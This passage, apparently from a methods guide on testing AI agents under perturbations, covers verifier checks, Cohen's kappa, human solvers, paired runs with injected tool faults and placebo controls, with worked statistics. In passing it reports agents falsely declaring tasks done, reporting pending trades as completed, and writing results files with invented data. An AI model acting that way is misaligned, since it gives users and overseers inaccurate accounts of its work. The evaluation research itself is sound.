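Where the benchmark supplies programs, they help with the last check. The system discards any candidate that fails a check and generates another.

Xu and colleagues' check on the expected answer is stricter than any of BreakingWeb's five rules. They instruct the verifier to reject any edit that makes a different answer correct, which would be grounds to reject the cable variant. But none of their four checks covers the target property, and they instruct the verifier to judge only those four points and not to rate difficulty. A variant can therefore pass all four while testing a different ability from the one a reader would infer from the family's name.

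The verifier can also be wrong about what it does check. It decides whether a solution remains by reading the task, without anyone having to carry out the solution, so it could approve a path that depends on a file the agent can't open. It didn't write the edit, but models trained on similar text may misread a task in similar ways, so a second model is probably a weaker check than a person or a program.

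The rule about the goal is hard to apply, even for its designers. Xu and colleagues' table of example edits illustrates an incorrect user request by changing a code repository's branch from "main" to "release". An agent that then works on the release branch has done exactly what the user asked. Unless something else in the task mentions the main branch, the change gives the task a new right answer, and the verifier should reject the edit.

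The verifier can also miss differences between the clean and damaged runs. The tasks in APEX-Agents have no earlier conversation to corrupt, so a model generates a plausible one and then damages it. Unless the clean run includes an undamaged copy of that conversation, the two runs differ by several extra messages as well as by the damage. A verifier that compares the edit with the chosen part of the input could still report that only that part had changed.

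Regenerating rejected candidates also creates a risk of accepting bad ones. Suppose no valid edit exists for some combination of task and family, and the verifier wrongly passes one bad candidate in ten. The system will then accept a bad variant after about ten tries on average. This is most likely with the families that suit a task least, which can't be skipped because every task needs a variant from all 12 families.

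Xu and colleagues report no human check of the verifier's decisions, though even a small one would be informative. If people read 100 randomly chosen variants that the verifier had accepted and found no bad ones, the true share of bad variants would very probably be below 3%, or 18 of the 600. If they found 15 bad ones, the paired drops would need to be re-examined.

### Cohen's kappa

When two people judge the same variants, the obvious measure is how often they agree. This can look impressive for a poor reason. If both accept nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if neither is reading carefully. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

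kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what two people would reach by accepting at random, each at their usual rate.

Suppose two raters each review 100 variants, with these results:

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 85 | 6 |
| First rater rejects | 6 | 3 |

They agree on 85 + 3 = 88 variants, or 88%. Each accepts 91 and rejects 9. By chance, both would accept 0.91 × 0.91 = 82.8% of the variants and both would reject 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.8%, which makes 83.6% in total. So

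kappa = (0.880 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27

If the raters had instead both accepted 44 cases and both rejected 44, again disagreeing on the other 12, with 6 in each direction, they would still agree on 88%. But chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.76.

The low value matters for admission because it reflects how rarely the raters reject the same variants. Each rater rejects 9, but only 3 variants are rejected by both. If every rejection is justified and the raters find problems independently, the second rater finds about a third of the bad variants, so its 9 rejections imply about 27 bad variants in all. A benchmark that requires both raters to accept would exclude the 15 that at least one of them rejected, but about 12 of the 85 variants it admitted, or one in seven, would still be bad.

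Those assumptions could bias the estimate in either direction. Some rejections will be mistakes, which would make it too high, and some flaws are hard for anyone to see, which would make it too low. But the calculation shows why "two reviewers approved every case" is weaker evidence than it sounds when nobody reports how often both reviewers rejected the same cases.

### Agreeing on what the agent did

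Published figures on rater agreement mostly describe agreement about outcomes, such as whether an agent broke a rule in a particular message. Fewer describe agreement about the test case itself, such as whether it isolates the property it is meant to test.

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for teams of agents that pass messages to one another, uses both kinds of judgement. Each task contains a planted item designed to trigger one kind of failure, such as a rule that other agents press one agent to break, or a false statement in one agent's context. People wrote 39 of the 900 tasks, and a language model drafted the other 861.

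To measure agreement, two people labelled the same 120 messages from agents. They judged whether the agent had broken its rule in some messages, and whether it had treated the false statement as true, which this reference calls *adoption*, in the others. The raters saw the planted item and the message but not the conversation before it. They agreed on 105 of the 120 messages (87.5%, kappa 0.739). Agreement was somewhat higher on broken rules (89.3%, kappa 0.751) than on adoption (84.4%, kappa 0.692).

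These are good figures for labels of this kind, but they came after a practice round in which the raters labelled 60 messages and discussed their disagreements. Mazumder and colleagues also rewrote the instructions before the final round.

Two raters disagreed about whether an agent had adopted a planted falsehood, which was that two services communicate on port 8080. The agent had asked whether the traffic on port 8080 went in both directions, so that it could set up the firewall. One rater read this as a clarifying question and answered that the agent had not adopted the falsehood. Mazumder and colleagues decided that it had, because the question presupposes that the port number is correct. The raters could have disagreed about this message even if both were certain that the task was a fair test of adoption.

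In a separate check, Mazumder and colleagues asked two reviewers whether each task the model had drafted isolated its intended failure. Both had to accept the task. About 10% of the tasks needed correction, most often because the links between agents were inconsistent or a required field was missing. There is no kappa for this review, so the 0.739 doesn't measure how well two people agree that a task isolates a property.

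The kappa of 0.739 may not carry over to a review of tasks, because kappa depends on how evenly the labels are split. Combined with 87.5% agreement, it implies chance agreement of about 52%, which is what two raters get when each gives one label roughly 60% of the time and the other 40%. The messages came from a pool that the team had rebalanced. A review that accepts nine tasks in ten has a more uneven split, so the same 87.5% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.3.

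All seven reviewers were also benchmark authors. They did not know who or what had written each task, which protects against favouring a colleague's work but not against shared assumptions about what each planted item ought to test. People who hadn't helped define the four failures might find that a task also requires other things.

Even the agreement on outcomes covers less than it may seem to. Language models label most of the messages in the benchmark. Mazumder and colleagues' main text describes agreement of 84.4% to 89.3% as agreement between model judges and people, but their appendix gives these figures for the two human raters. On 270 messages, people agreed with GPT 4.1 mini 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.688) and with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 82.2% of the time (kappa 0.600). GPT 4.1 mini also tended to undercount broken rules, missing 19 violations that the human rater had found and reporting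 only 4 that the rater had not. The published scores come from a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which doesn't appear in the paper's table of agreement.

### When a program assigns the label

Designers can avoid rater disagreement by having a program label the outcomes. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) does this for single tool calls, using 40 deterministic tools. When a call fails, the program checks in order whether the agent called a tool, used a valid format, chose the right tool and filled in the arguments correctly, and then whether execution succeeded. It labels the failure by the earliest step that could have caused it, so an agent that chooses the wrong tool and then fills in the wrong arguments gets the label for choosing the wrong tool.

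Two people who run this program on the same record will always get the same label, so reliability is perfect by construction. The label can still be wrong, and people can check this by reading a sample of records and comparing their own diagnoses with the program's. This audit would cover only the outcomes, so it would not establish that a variant with, say, a vague tool description makes it harder to choose a tool and changes nothing else.

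Zheng and colleagues do include one measure that bears on isolation. They record a *boundary violation* when a failure begins outside the steps that the family is supposed to affect. If variants that change tool descriptions often caused failures in reading the tool's output, the many violations would be good reason to doubt that the family tests what it claims.

A low violation rate would be weaker evidence. For each family, the designers decide in advance which failures they expect and which others they will allow as side effects. The program traces an allowed side effect back to an earlier step, so a longer list of allowed effects leads to fewer violations. A tester who wants to use this rate as evidence should settle the lists before seeing any failures, and publish them.

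### Can people solve the variants?

Yin and colleagues had people attempt 140 tasks from their catalogue, four for each combination of seven websites and five difficulty levels. Four research assistants recorded every task both on the unmodified site and with the intervention. They worked on sites they had not designed and saw the instruction, but not the intervention's name or behaviour label.

Each person attempted a task twice in the same condition. They had only the instruction on the first attempt. They then repeated the task immediately after the site reset, whether or not they had succeeded.

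| Condition | Attempt | Passed | Median time | Median browser events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | First | 76.4% | 75.7 s | 37 |
| Intervention | First | 66.4% | 82.0 s | 47 |
| Clean | Repeat | 80.7% | 32.3 s | 26.5 |
| Intervention | Repeat | 75.0% | 39.7 s | 32 |

The intervention lowered the pass rate by 10.0 points (14 of 140 tasks) on first attempts and by 5.7 points (8 of 140) on repeats. It also slowed people by 8% on first attempts and 23% on repeats.

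The six main agents lost between 17.9 and 27.6 points over the full catalogue, which Yin and colleagues describe as three to five times the human drop on repeat attempts. But the agents had one attempt at each condition and no memory of any other, so people's first attempts are the fairer comparison. The agents' drops are about two to three times as large as the human drop on first attempts.

The human drops are also imprecise. If the two conditions are treated as separate samples of 140, each drop has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Matching the tasks should narrow that somewhat, but the true human drops could plausibly be close to zero or close to those of the more robust agents.

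Yin and colleagues always gave the clean task and its intervention to different people, so that experience with one couldn't help with the other. This was sensible, but people's pass rates varied a lot. On first attempts at clean tasks, one person passed 88.6% and another 60.0%. Each person did 35 tasks in each condition, so a generally weak participant lowers both averages by about the same amount. For a single task, though, the difference between the clean and intervention results also reflects differences between the two people.

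A second audit shows how much the result depends on who attempts the task. Four more annotators repeated 35 of the recorded cases, one for each combination of site and difficulty, so that two people had attempted each task in the same condition. Both passed or both failed in 68.6% of cases. The team sent 11 of the 35 for further review.

That agreement is barely better than chance. If both people pass about 78% of the time, the average for repeat attempts in the main study, their results would match by chance in about 66% of cases. Kappa would be about 0.1, though with only 35 cases the true value could be much higher or lower. Whether a person finishes one of these tasks seems to depend heavily on slips and on who the person is. In six cases the second person found a shorter valid route, so the recorded human routes aren't always the shortest.

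### Small numbers for single behaviours

The study becomes thinner when the tasks are divided by behaviour. Converting the published percentages for repeat attempts into tasks gives:

| Behaviour | Tasks | Passed, clean | Passed, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 45 | 38 | 31 |
| Planning | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| State tracking | 22 | 16 | 15 |
| Backtracking | 22 | 21 | 22 |
| Patience | 7 | 2 | 5 |
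| Exploration | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Verification | 20 | 19 | 17 |

In the patience group, people's pass rate rose by 42.9 points when the site was slow or returned errors, a figure based on three tasks. Delays are unlikely to help, so the rise is more likely due to chance and to different people doing the two conditions. Yin and colleagues say that they have too few participants to estimate how much people differ within a behaviour, and that the rates for single behaviours are uncertain. To use drops in human pass rates to match the difficulty of different families, a tester would need many more attempts than this.

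Two of the rows are still informative. Backtracking variants lowered the main agents' scores by between 25.6 and 37.8 points, but people passed all 22 backtracking variants on the repeat attempt, so the agents' failures there aren't explained by the tasks being impossible.

The grounding results are less reassuring. People lost seven tasks on an immediate repeat, almost as many as the net loss over the whole study. Some of the variants may simply be hard. But decoys like the $7.99 cables, where a careful shopper can't tell which product the grader counts as correct, would also produce this pattern. Reading the failed human attempts would show which explanation is right.

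### What a human success proves

If even one person passes a variant, then a solution exists, the site allows it and the grader accepts it. A written rule or verifier doesn't give the same assurance, because it depends on someone's prediction of what would happen.

A human failure shows much less, since another person might well have passed. People also failed 27 of the 140 clean tasks on the repeat attempt, even though those tasks contained no intervention. The assurance covers only the variants that someone solved. People solved 105 of the 140 variants in the study on repeat attempts, and no participant tried the other 379 in the catalogue.

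A solver can also succeed by luck. Someone who picks one of the four cheapest cables at random will pass that part of the task a quarter of the time, and the record will list the variant as solvable. Using two or three solvers for each variant would make a lucky success more likely to be noticed.

Human success on a test case is little help in explaining why agents fail it. If people easily handle a false "Saved" message and agents don't, the agents may be failing to check their work, as the label "verification" implies. But people and agents also receive different information. A person sees the whole page and may notice without trying that the number on the cart icon hasn't changed. A text-based agent gets a list of page elements, and when its conversation grows too long, the software replaces the oldest messages with a short summary. A detour that takes a person ten seconds could make the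 conversation long enough that the summary omits something the agent needed. The agent would then fail because of its memory, even though any shopper can solve the variant.

The gap between people and agents rules out the explanation that the intervention makes the task much harder for everyone. The target property is one of several explanations that remain.

Testers could learn more from human solvers by asking them which behaviour a variant required. After the repeat attempt, Yin and colleagues offered participants an optional form on which to rate the clarity and realism of the task and how natural the complication felt. Participants could also report a suspected bug, an ambiguous instruction or another valid strategy. The form did not ask what they had to do to get past the change. Their answers would have been a direct check on the variant's label, because they had just dealt with the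 variant and had never seen the label. A tester could show participants the seven behaviours, ask which one they had needed most and whether they had needed any others, and compute kappa between their answers and the official labels. This would measure how well a variant isolates a behaviour in people, though the result may not hold for agents.

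## Paired runs with tool and environment faults

Admission checks and human solvers can show that a variant is fair, but finding out how it affects the agent requires running the agent. The difference between a clean run and an intervention run reflects the fault and anything else that changed, including random variation.

### What pairing holds fixed

Each task serves as its own control. If the airline agent can't handle group bookings even when every tool works, it fails a group booking in both runs, which adds nothing to the paired drop. The model, its software, the instruction, the starting database, the grader and the limits on steps and time are also the same in both runs, so a large drop can't come from harder tasks or a stricter grader.

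A difference between paired runs can still have other explanations. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so some results would have changed without the fault. The fault injector might slow down every tool. An agent might handle a timeout message well in one part of its context and badly in another. Even when the fault clearly causes the failure, the agent may lack some ability other than the one the test is supposed to measure. Sometimes an agent finishes without encountering the fault, which can be detected only by checking the trace.

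### BreakingWeb's agent results

Yin and colleagues ran six agents on all 519 task pairs. The agents used models from late 2025 and early 2026 and shared the same text-based browser software, with a limit of 40 actions per run. The grader ignores what the agent says and compares the website's database before and after the run:

score = weighted share of required changes made − penalties for forbidden changes

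The score can't go below 0 or above 1, and a run passes only if it scores 1 with no penalty. One task asks the agent to mark five unread invoice emails as read. An agent that marks only four gets partial credit but fails. An agent that marks all five also fails if it marks an unrelated message.

| Agent's model | Passed, clean | Passed, intervention | Paired drop (points) | Relative degradation |
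|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 20.6 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 | 54% |

Near misses explain only part of the drop. If a score of 0.5 counted as a pass, the average drop would be 16.6 points instead of 22.9. The action limit explains almost none of the drop, because it ended only 27 of the 3,114 runs in each condition. Yin and colleagues also repeated 36 failed Opus runs that had hit the limit, allowing 60 actions and more time. Eight passed, four in each condition, so the gap between the conditions didn't change.

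Yin and colleagues report that 75% of failures under intervention were *belief failures*, in which the agent itself ended the run as finished while the website still lacked a change the task required. A program assigns this label from the agent's last action and the grader's checks. The agent doesn't have to claim success to receive the label, so the label doesn't establish that the agent believed it had succeeded.

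The 75% also covers only the 1,841 failures that the program could classify. Another 250 runs ended in other ways, such as by hitting a limit or returning a response that the software couldn't read. Comparing the pass rates with the number of classified failures shows that all 250 belong to the two Claude agents. With these runs included, belief failures make up 66% of all failures, about 43% of Opus's and 49% of Sonnet's.

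More seriously, Yin and colleagues give no such breakdown for the clean runs, though the six agents also failed about 1,380 of those. From the published rates, I estimate that in only about 40% of the failed intervention runs had the agent passed the same task in the clean run. In the rest, the agent failed with or without the fault, so most of the failures behind the 75% figure may have little to do with the interventions.

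The agents may well also stop too early on normal websites. Four of them declared the task finished in at least 99% of their intervention runs. If they did so equally often in clean runs, between 28% and 67% of their clean-run declarations were wrong, depending on the agent. To show that false success messages cause early stopping, a tester would have to show that agents stop early more often when the messages appear.

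The same models failed differently when run with other software. Yin and colleagues gave three of them only screenshots, and their clean pass rates fell by 21 to 51 points. Action failures, mostly repeating an action without progress, made up 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's classified failures with text and 72% with screenshots. A paired drop and any diagnosis drawn from it therefore describe a model together with its software.

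### Do the failures match the labels?

The return-item variant is labelled backtracking. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed it by not re-reading the order after a forged success response. The agent had no sign that a path was blocked, so this was a failure of verification, which the shared instructions had told every agent to do before finishing. Because the agent passed the clean run, its paired drop of 1.0, the largest possible, still counts towards the average for backtracking.

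In a second case, the same agent did backtrack. It had to sell the worst-performing shares in an account and buy more of the best performer with the money. When the site rejected its first orders with a server error, the agent switched to the advanced trading page and placed a different kind of order. The site then returned a forged success response with the order marked as pending, but the agent reported that both trades had gone through. Yin and colleagues list this case under both backtracking and verification, which fits the events better than either label alone.

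This second case may also break their rule that an agent must be able to recover. They say the site forges a response to every later attempt and the trades never go through. If so, an agent that checked would have found the problem but had no way to fix it, and it would have scored zero even if it reported the failure.

Two cases can't show how common this is, but Yin and colleagues also publish failure counts for each label:

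| Label | Classified failures | Belief failures |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 289 | 88% |
| Grounding | 636 | 81% |
| Planning | 161 | 74% |
| Verification | 253 | 73% |
| Exploration | 134 | 65% |
| State tracking | 284 | 61% |
| Patience | 84 | 56% |

Verification ranks fourth in these counts. It should rank first if the labels identified what agents lack and if agents that finished with a required change missing usually hadn't checked their work. The counts are only a rough test because they include tasks that the agents also failed in the clean runs, but they still suggest that a low score on the backtracking variants often reflects a failure to check.

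The mechanism predicts the damage better than the label does, though only the paired drops make this clear. Agents failed 70% of fabricated-success runs, close to the 67% for all intervention runs. Yin and colleagues found paired drops of 4.8 points in variants with only decoys, 51.5 in those with only silent failures, and 57.1 in those with both. They didn't assign mechanisms to tasks at random, so the tasks may differ in other ways, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

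Some of the variants labeled as grounding tests, such as the one with the $7.99 cables, combine decoys with silent failures. If silent failures cause most of the performance loss, part of the drop recorded under grounding actually reflects problems with verification.

A tester can separate the two by running each task four times: with neither mechanism, with each alone, and with both. Yin and colleagues did this on 60 tasks with three agents to test whether the combination did more damage than the sum of the separate effects. The estimated difference was 6.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 14.4, so the evidence doesn't show that combining them did extra damage. The same design could test the labels by comparing backtracking variants with and without the forged response.

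### Why counting lost tasks overstates the effect

Yin and colleagues also report that, on average, each agent failed under intervention on 49.4% of the tasks it had solved in the clean run. The figure is accurate but overstates how much the interventions lowered overall performance, because it counts tasks that changed from pass to fail and ignores those that changed from fail to pass.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes 80 without the intervention and 60 with it. Of the 80 tasks it originally passed, it now fails 26, and of the 20 it originally failed, it now passes 6. It has lost 26/80 = 32.5% of the tasks it originally passed, but its relative degradation is 20/80 = 25%.

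Suppose the tester had instead repeated the clean run, and 10 tasks had gone from pass to fail while 10 others had gone from fail to pass. The agent would still pass 80 tasks, but it would have "lost" 10/80 = 12.5% of the tasks it originally solved, with no fault present.

| Result of first clean run | Tasks | Pass a second clean run | Pass under intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 80 | 70 | 54 |
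| Failed | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 60 |

The problem comes from selecting tasks by their first result. Some of the 80 passes were lucky, and the agent won't necessarily repeat them, so the right comparison for the 54 passes under intervention is the 70 in the second clean run, not the original 80. That gives a drop of 16 tasks out of 80, or 20 points. Among the 20 tasks that the agent first failed, which the headline figure leaves out, the intervention also lowers the pass rate by 20 points, from 10 passes to 6.

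More generally, let p be the chance that the agent passes a task clean and q the chance that it passes under intervention. If the runs are independent, the expected share of solved tasks lost is

Σ p(1 − q) / Σ p

where the sums run over all tasks. When the intervention has no effect, q equals p, and the share is still above zero unless every task is a certain pass or a certain fail. An agent that passes every task half the time would "lose" half of its solved tasks with no intervention.

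For BreakingWeb, relative degradation averages about 42% over the six agents, compared with the 49.4% of clean passes lost under faults. The gap is widest for the weakest agent, GPT-5.4-mini. It passed about 172 tasks in the clean run and failed 117 of them (68%) under faults, but it also passed about 24 that it had failed clean, so its relative degradation is 54%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about 13 tasks this way. Faults rarely make a task easier, so most of these gains probably come from tasks that the agent could have passed clean but happened to fail. The gains also understate how much results vary between runs, because a second clean run, with no faults to block passes, would probably have produced more.

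Pairing does reduce the margin of error. In the example, the margin on the 20-point drop is about 10.4 points with pairing, and would be about 12.4 with different tasks in each condition. The reduction depends on how consistently the agent passes or fails the same task, so it is small for an erratic agent.

### Repeating the clean run

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites a finding that agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. Noise could easily explain a 3-point drop on a single pair of runs, but not a 20-point drop over hundreds of tasks. It might also explain a ranking of families based on 24 or 38 variants each.

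Yin and colleagues repeated parts of their experiment. Across three repetitions on the same 140 tasks, the drop averaged 27.1 points for Opus 4.7 and 27.6 for Sonnet 4.6, and varied by only a few points. On another 56 tasks, they changed the random seed, which gave each site different records and a different starting state. Scores fell in all six comparisons (two agents with three seeds each), though the interval for one included zero.

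This is good evidence that the average drop is real, but it doesn't show which task results changed because of the intervention. An average can stay the same while different tasks fail each time. To find out, a tester needs to know how often results change between two clean runs. Yin and colleagues don't report that rate, though the repetitions on the 140 tasks should contain the data to calculate it.

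Repeating every clean run once would improve a new test. It increases the number of runs by only half and gives a baseline for every claim about lost tasks. For families with few variants, repeating both conditions several times would be better, because a pass rate for each task is much more informative than a single pass or fail. More repetitions don't make up for too few tasks, though, since they only measure the same few variants more precisely.

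### Placebo interventions

A repeated clean run accounts for chance but not for side effects of the fault-injection equipment. A tester can check for these with a *placebo*, a run with all the equipment in place but no fault. BreakingWeb partly does this, because the code that intercepts network requests is installed but inactive in its clean runs.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) ran the placebo as a separate condition in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. They studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. Their program between the agent and the tool server can delay, alter, drop or replace a response.

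To choose a realistic mix of faults, Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public projects that provide such tools. A language model sorted the reported failures by kind and persistence. Two researchers who labelled a sample of 117 agreed closely (kappa 0.93 for kind and 0.80 for persistence). In the resulting mix, 71% of the faults return an explicit error and 91% are permanent. Iannillo and colleagues call it a stress profile because people are more likely to report faults that persist.

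They ran 25 tasks three times each under three conditions: without the program, with the program passing everything through unchanged, and with faults. They repeated this for every combination of two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and three kinds of agent software, for a total of 1,350 runs. A language model scored the completed runs from 0 to 10.

The placebo had little effect. Scores with the placebo did not differ significantly from scores without the program in any comparison, after correcting for the number of tests, and the largest average difference was 0.55 points. One combination of model and software scored slightly lower with the placebo on all three measures, so a small effect is possible. The faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23, a drop almost nine times as large as the biggest placebo difference, so the program alone can't explain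 it.

In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer without using the tools properly. One agent converted units from memory, made no tool call, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. The same behaviour occurred in 21 placebo runs and 16 runs without the program, so most of it was not a response to faults. Without these controls, a tester might conclude that faults drive agents to make up answers.

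The placebo runs also matter for comparing models. With faults, the larger model completed 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%. The larger model also completed fewer placebo runs, 96.9% against 99.1%. About half of the 4.4-point gap was therefore there without faults, and the other half is within the range of chance, so these results don't show that the larger model copes worse with faults.

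Comparison with the placebo doesn't show what the drop in score means. The program usually picks one fault per run and applies it to every tool. About two-thirds of the time, it picks a permanent error, so every tool call fails for the rest of the run and retrying or switching tools can't help. One agent told the user that it couldn't search for nearby places and offered to try another way, and it scored 0.0 on every measure. Another met the same kind of error on a task about upcoming conferences, answered from memory, and scored 9.4. The score falls when tools fail, but it doesn't distinguish agents that respond well from agents that respond badly.

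The number of faults in a run also depends on the agent. One kind of agent software encountered 8.6 faults per run on average, compared with about 2 for the other two, mainly because it made more tool calls. Its performance also dropped slightly more, but Iannillo and colleagues treat the evidence that the software makes a difference as only suggestive. In 12.2% of the runs where faults were enabled, none occurred.

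A placebo can resemble the fault more closely than this. For the airline agent's refund timeout, the tester could have the refund tool wait just as long and then return the correct result. If the agent fails as often as it does with the timeout, the delay, rather than the missing confirmation, is causing the failures. For decoys, the tester could add the same number of products at clearly higher prices, which makes the page longer without making the choice harder.

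### One error delivered in different ways

Anyone designing a fault has to decide where the error message appears and what surrounds it. Woo and colleagues found that, for some models, these choices determine whether the agent recovers.

One study tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using software that always gives the same output for the same input. It could therefore stop a conversation at a failed tool call, present the failure in several ways, and attribute any difference in the next action to the presentation. As a check, it reran 630 artificial conversations and 36 from real coding sessions, and every rerun matched the original.

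The errors were of three types. After a temporary failure, the model should repeat the call. If the error names a wrong value, the model should correct that value. If the service refuses access, the model should stop and tell the user.

In the first study, six models received temporary failures in the usual form, as tool call results. Five repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. Woo and colleagues then removed the failed call and described the same failure in a note attached to the user's request, without saying what to do about it. The same five models repeated the call almost every time. A tester who used only the first form would have concluded that these models were poor at retrying.

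The change had a cost, because two of the models became worse at stopping when access was refused. In later tests, Woo and colleagues added a sentence stating the right action. The results for one model, Llama-3.3-70B, on errors where it should stop were:

| How the error appears | Stops correctly |
|---|---|
| As an ordinary tool result, with no added note | 95% |
| Failed call removed, note attached to the user's earlier request | 2% |
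| Failed call kept, same note in a new message after it | 100% |

The second and third rows use exactly the same note, but a benchmark using one form would lead readers to conclude that the model almost never knows when to stop, and using the other, that it always does. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Even with "Do not call any tool again." added to the first kind of note, it still failed to stop in all 60 cases, but it stopped in 59 when the note came in a new message.

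Most models were much less sensitive to this choice. Without the two Llama models, the average difference between the two forms of the note was 0.2 points or less. The models tested also always produced their most likely output, while agents in use often sample at random. Because the note gives the right action, these later results measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it can work out what to do.

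Woo and colleagues then built the third form into software that detects errors and adds the note automatically, and tested it on ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues. Success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. With temporary errors, Qwen3-8B went from passing 3% of runs to 43%. The model could clearly retry once it knew that the failure was temporary, so its original low score probably reflected a failure to diagnose the error rather than an inability to recover. On a second benchmark, which scores the final state after a longer conversation, the software made no measurable difference.

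The notes also changed what agents did when they couldn't succeed. In a small test with two models and six coding tasks, a data service refused access. With the notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with the other, and it wrote a results file with invented data in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively.

A result from one form of an error supports a claim only about that form. To claim that the airline agent recovers badly from timeouts, a tester should deliver the timeout in at least two realistic ways, such as a bare error code and an explanatory message, and report both scores. If the scores differ greatly, "poor fault recovery" is too broad a description.

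Testers can also do the reverse by keeping the model's output fixed and changing the software that carries it out. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, did this with 96 recorded model responses. After crashes and repeated requests, three simpler versions of the software each carried out the same action more than once in 117 of 200 cases. A version that recorded each action and checked for duplicates never repeated an action. If the airline agent refunds a customer twice after a timeout, the drop between paired runs may come from a missing safeguard in its software rather than a mistake by the model.

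## Paired runs with misleading information and changed goals

When the refund tool times out, the airline still owes the customer half her fare, so the tester can grade the runs with and without the timeout against the same final database. But giving the agent misleading information or changing the user's goal can change which outcome is correct. If it does and the tester still grades against the old one, an agent that handles the change well scores zero, and the drop in score between the paired runs looks like a weakness in the agent.

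Whether an edit changes the right answer depends largely on who decides the matter. An expired policy document doesn't alter the refund rules now in force, but the customer chooses her own flight, so an edit to her message can change the right answer.

Xu and colleagues describe an episode that falls between these cases. The agent had to decide whether a client that had published guidance on its profit margins needed to file an additional 8-K, the form American companies use to report important events. The intervention changed a plan carried over from an earlier conversation to point to an internal policy note instead of previous filings. The agent then read a draft memo from counsel, never opened the final memo or the matching precedent, and wrongly answered that the client had to file. The correct legal answer hadn't changed, so this was a real failure. But the agent was also following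 the plan it was given, and the score can't show whether it trusted the plan too readily or assumed that the user had chosen those sources.

### Ten models on AgentPerturb

Xu and colleagues ran ten models with the same agent software on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Each model attempted every task once without an intervention and once under each of the 12 intervention families, so its score on each benchmark comes from 25 clean runs and 300 intervention runs.

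| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → intervention | Relative degradation | Toolathlon, clean → intervention | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
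| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average score | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

The percentages in the last row are losses in the average score. Averaging the ten models' individual percentage losses instead gives 21.6% for APEX-Agents and 29.9% for Toolathlon. On Toolathlon, the models with the lowest clean scores tended to lose the largest share of their score.

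Xu and colleagues ran each case only once, so the figures for single models are much less certain than the averages. On Toolathlon, one clean task is worth 4 points. GLM-5.2, which Xu and colleagues call the least robust model there, had a larger loss than Qwen3.8-Max only because it passed four clean tasks rather than three. Both scored 7.1 under intervention. Kimi-K3 looks like the most robust model on APEX-Agents, partly because its clean score was only 40.0. Full credit on two more clean tasks would have raised its loss from 2.5% to 19%.

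Chance probably doesn't explain the largest drops. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 41 points on APEX-Agents, or about ten tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost fewer than 4 points.

Xu and colleagues compared families using the five models that had results for every family on both benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, edits to procedures did the most damage of the four targets, and redundant information did the most of the three edit types, but several families were almost equally harmful. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message did far more damage than any other family.

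Some of this difference may come from how the tasks were chosen and the edits written. The 25 Toolathlon tasks are those, out of 79, on which all the runs finished within the computing budget, so they may not be typical. The redundant edits to messages and procedures often add at least 300 words of backstory or unrelated tutorials, so their effect on APEX-Agents could come from the extra length as well as the distraction. A clean input padded to the same length with accurate repetition would help separate the two.

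### When the right response is to ask

In some of AgentPerturb's "missing" cases, the agent can succeed only by asking the user for the deleted detail. Suppose the airline customer has two bookings, and the tester deletes the sentence that says which one to cancel. An agent that guesses has an even chance of cancelling the wrong flight. This variant therefore tests clarification, which means noticing that a detail is missing and asking the user for it.

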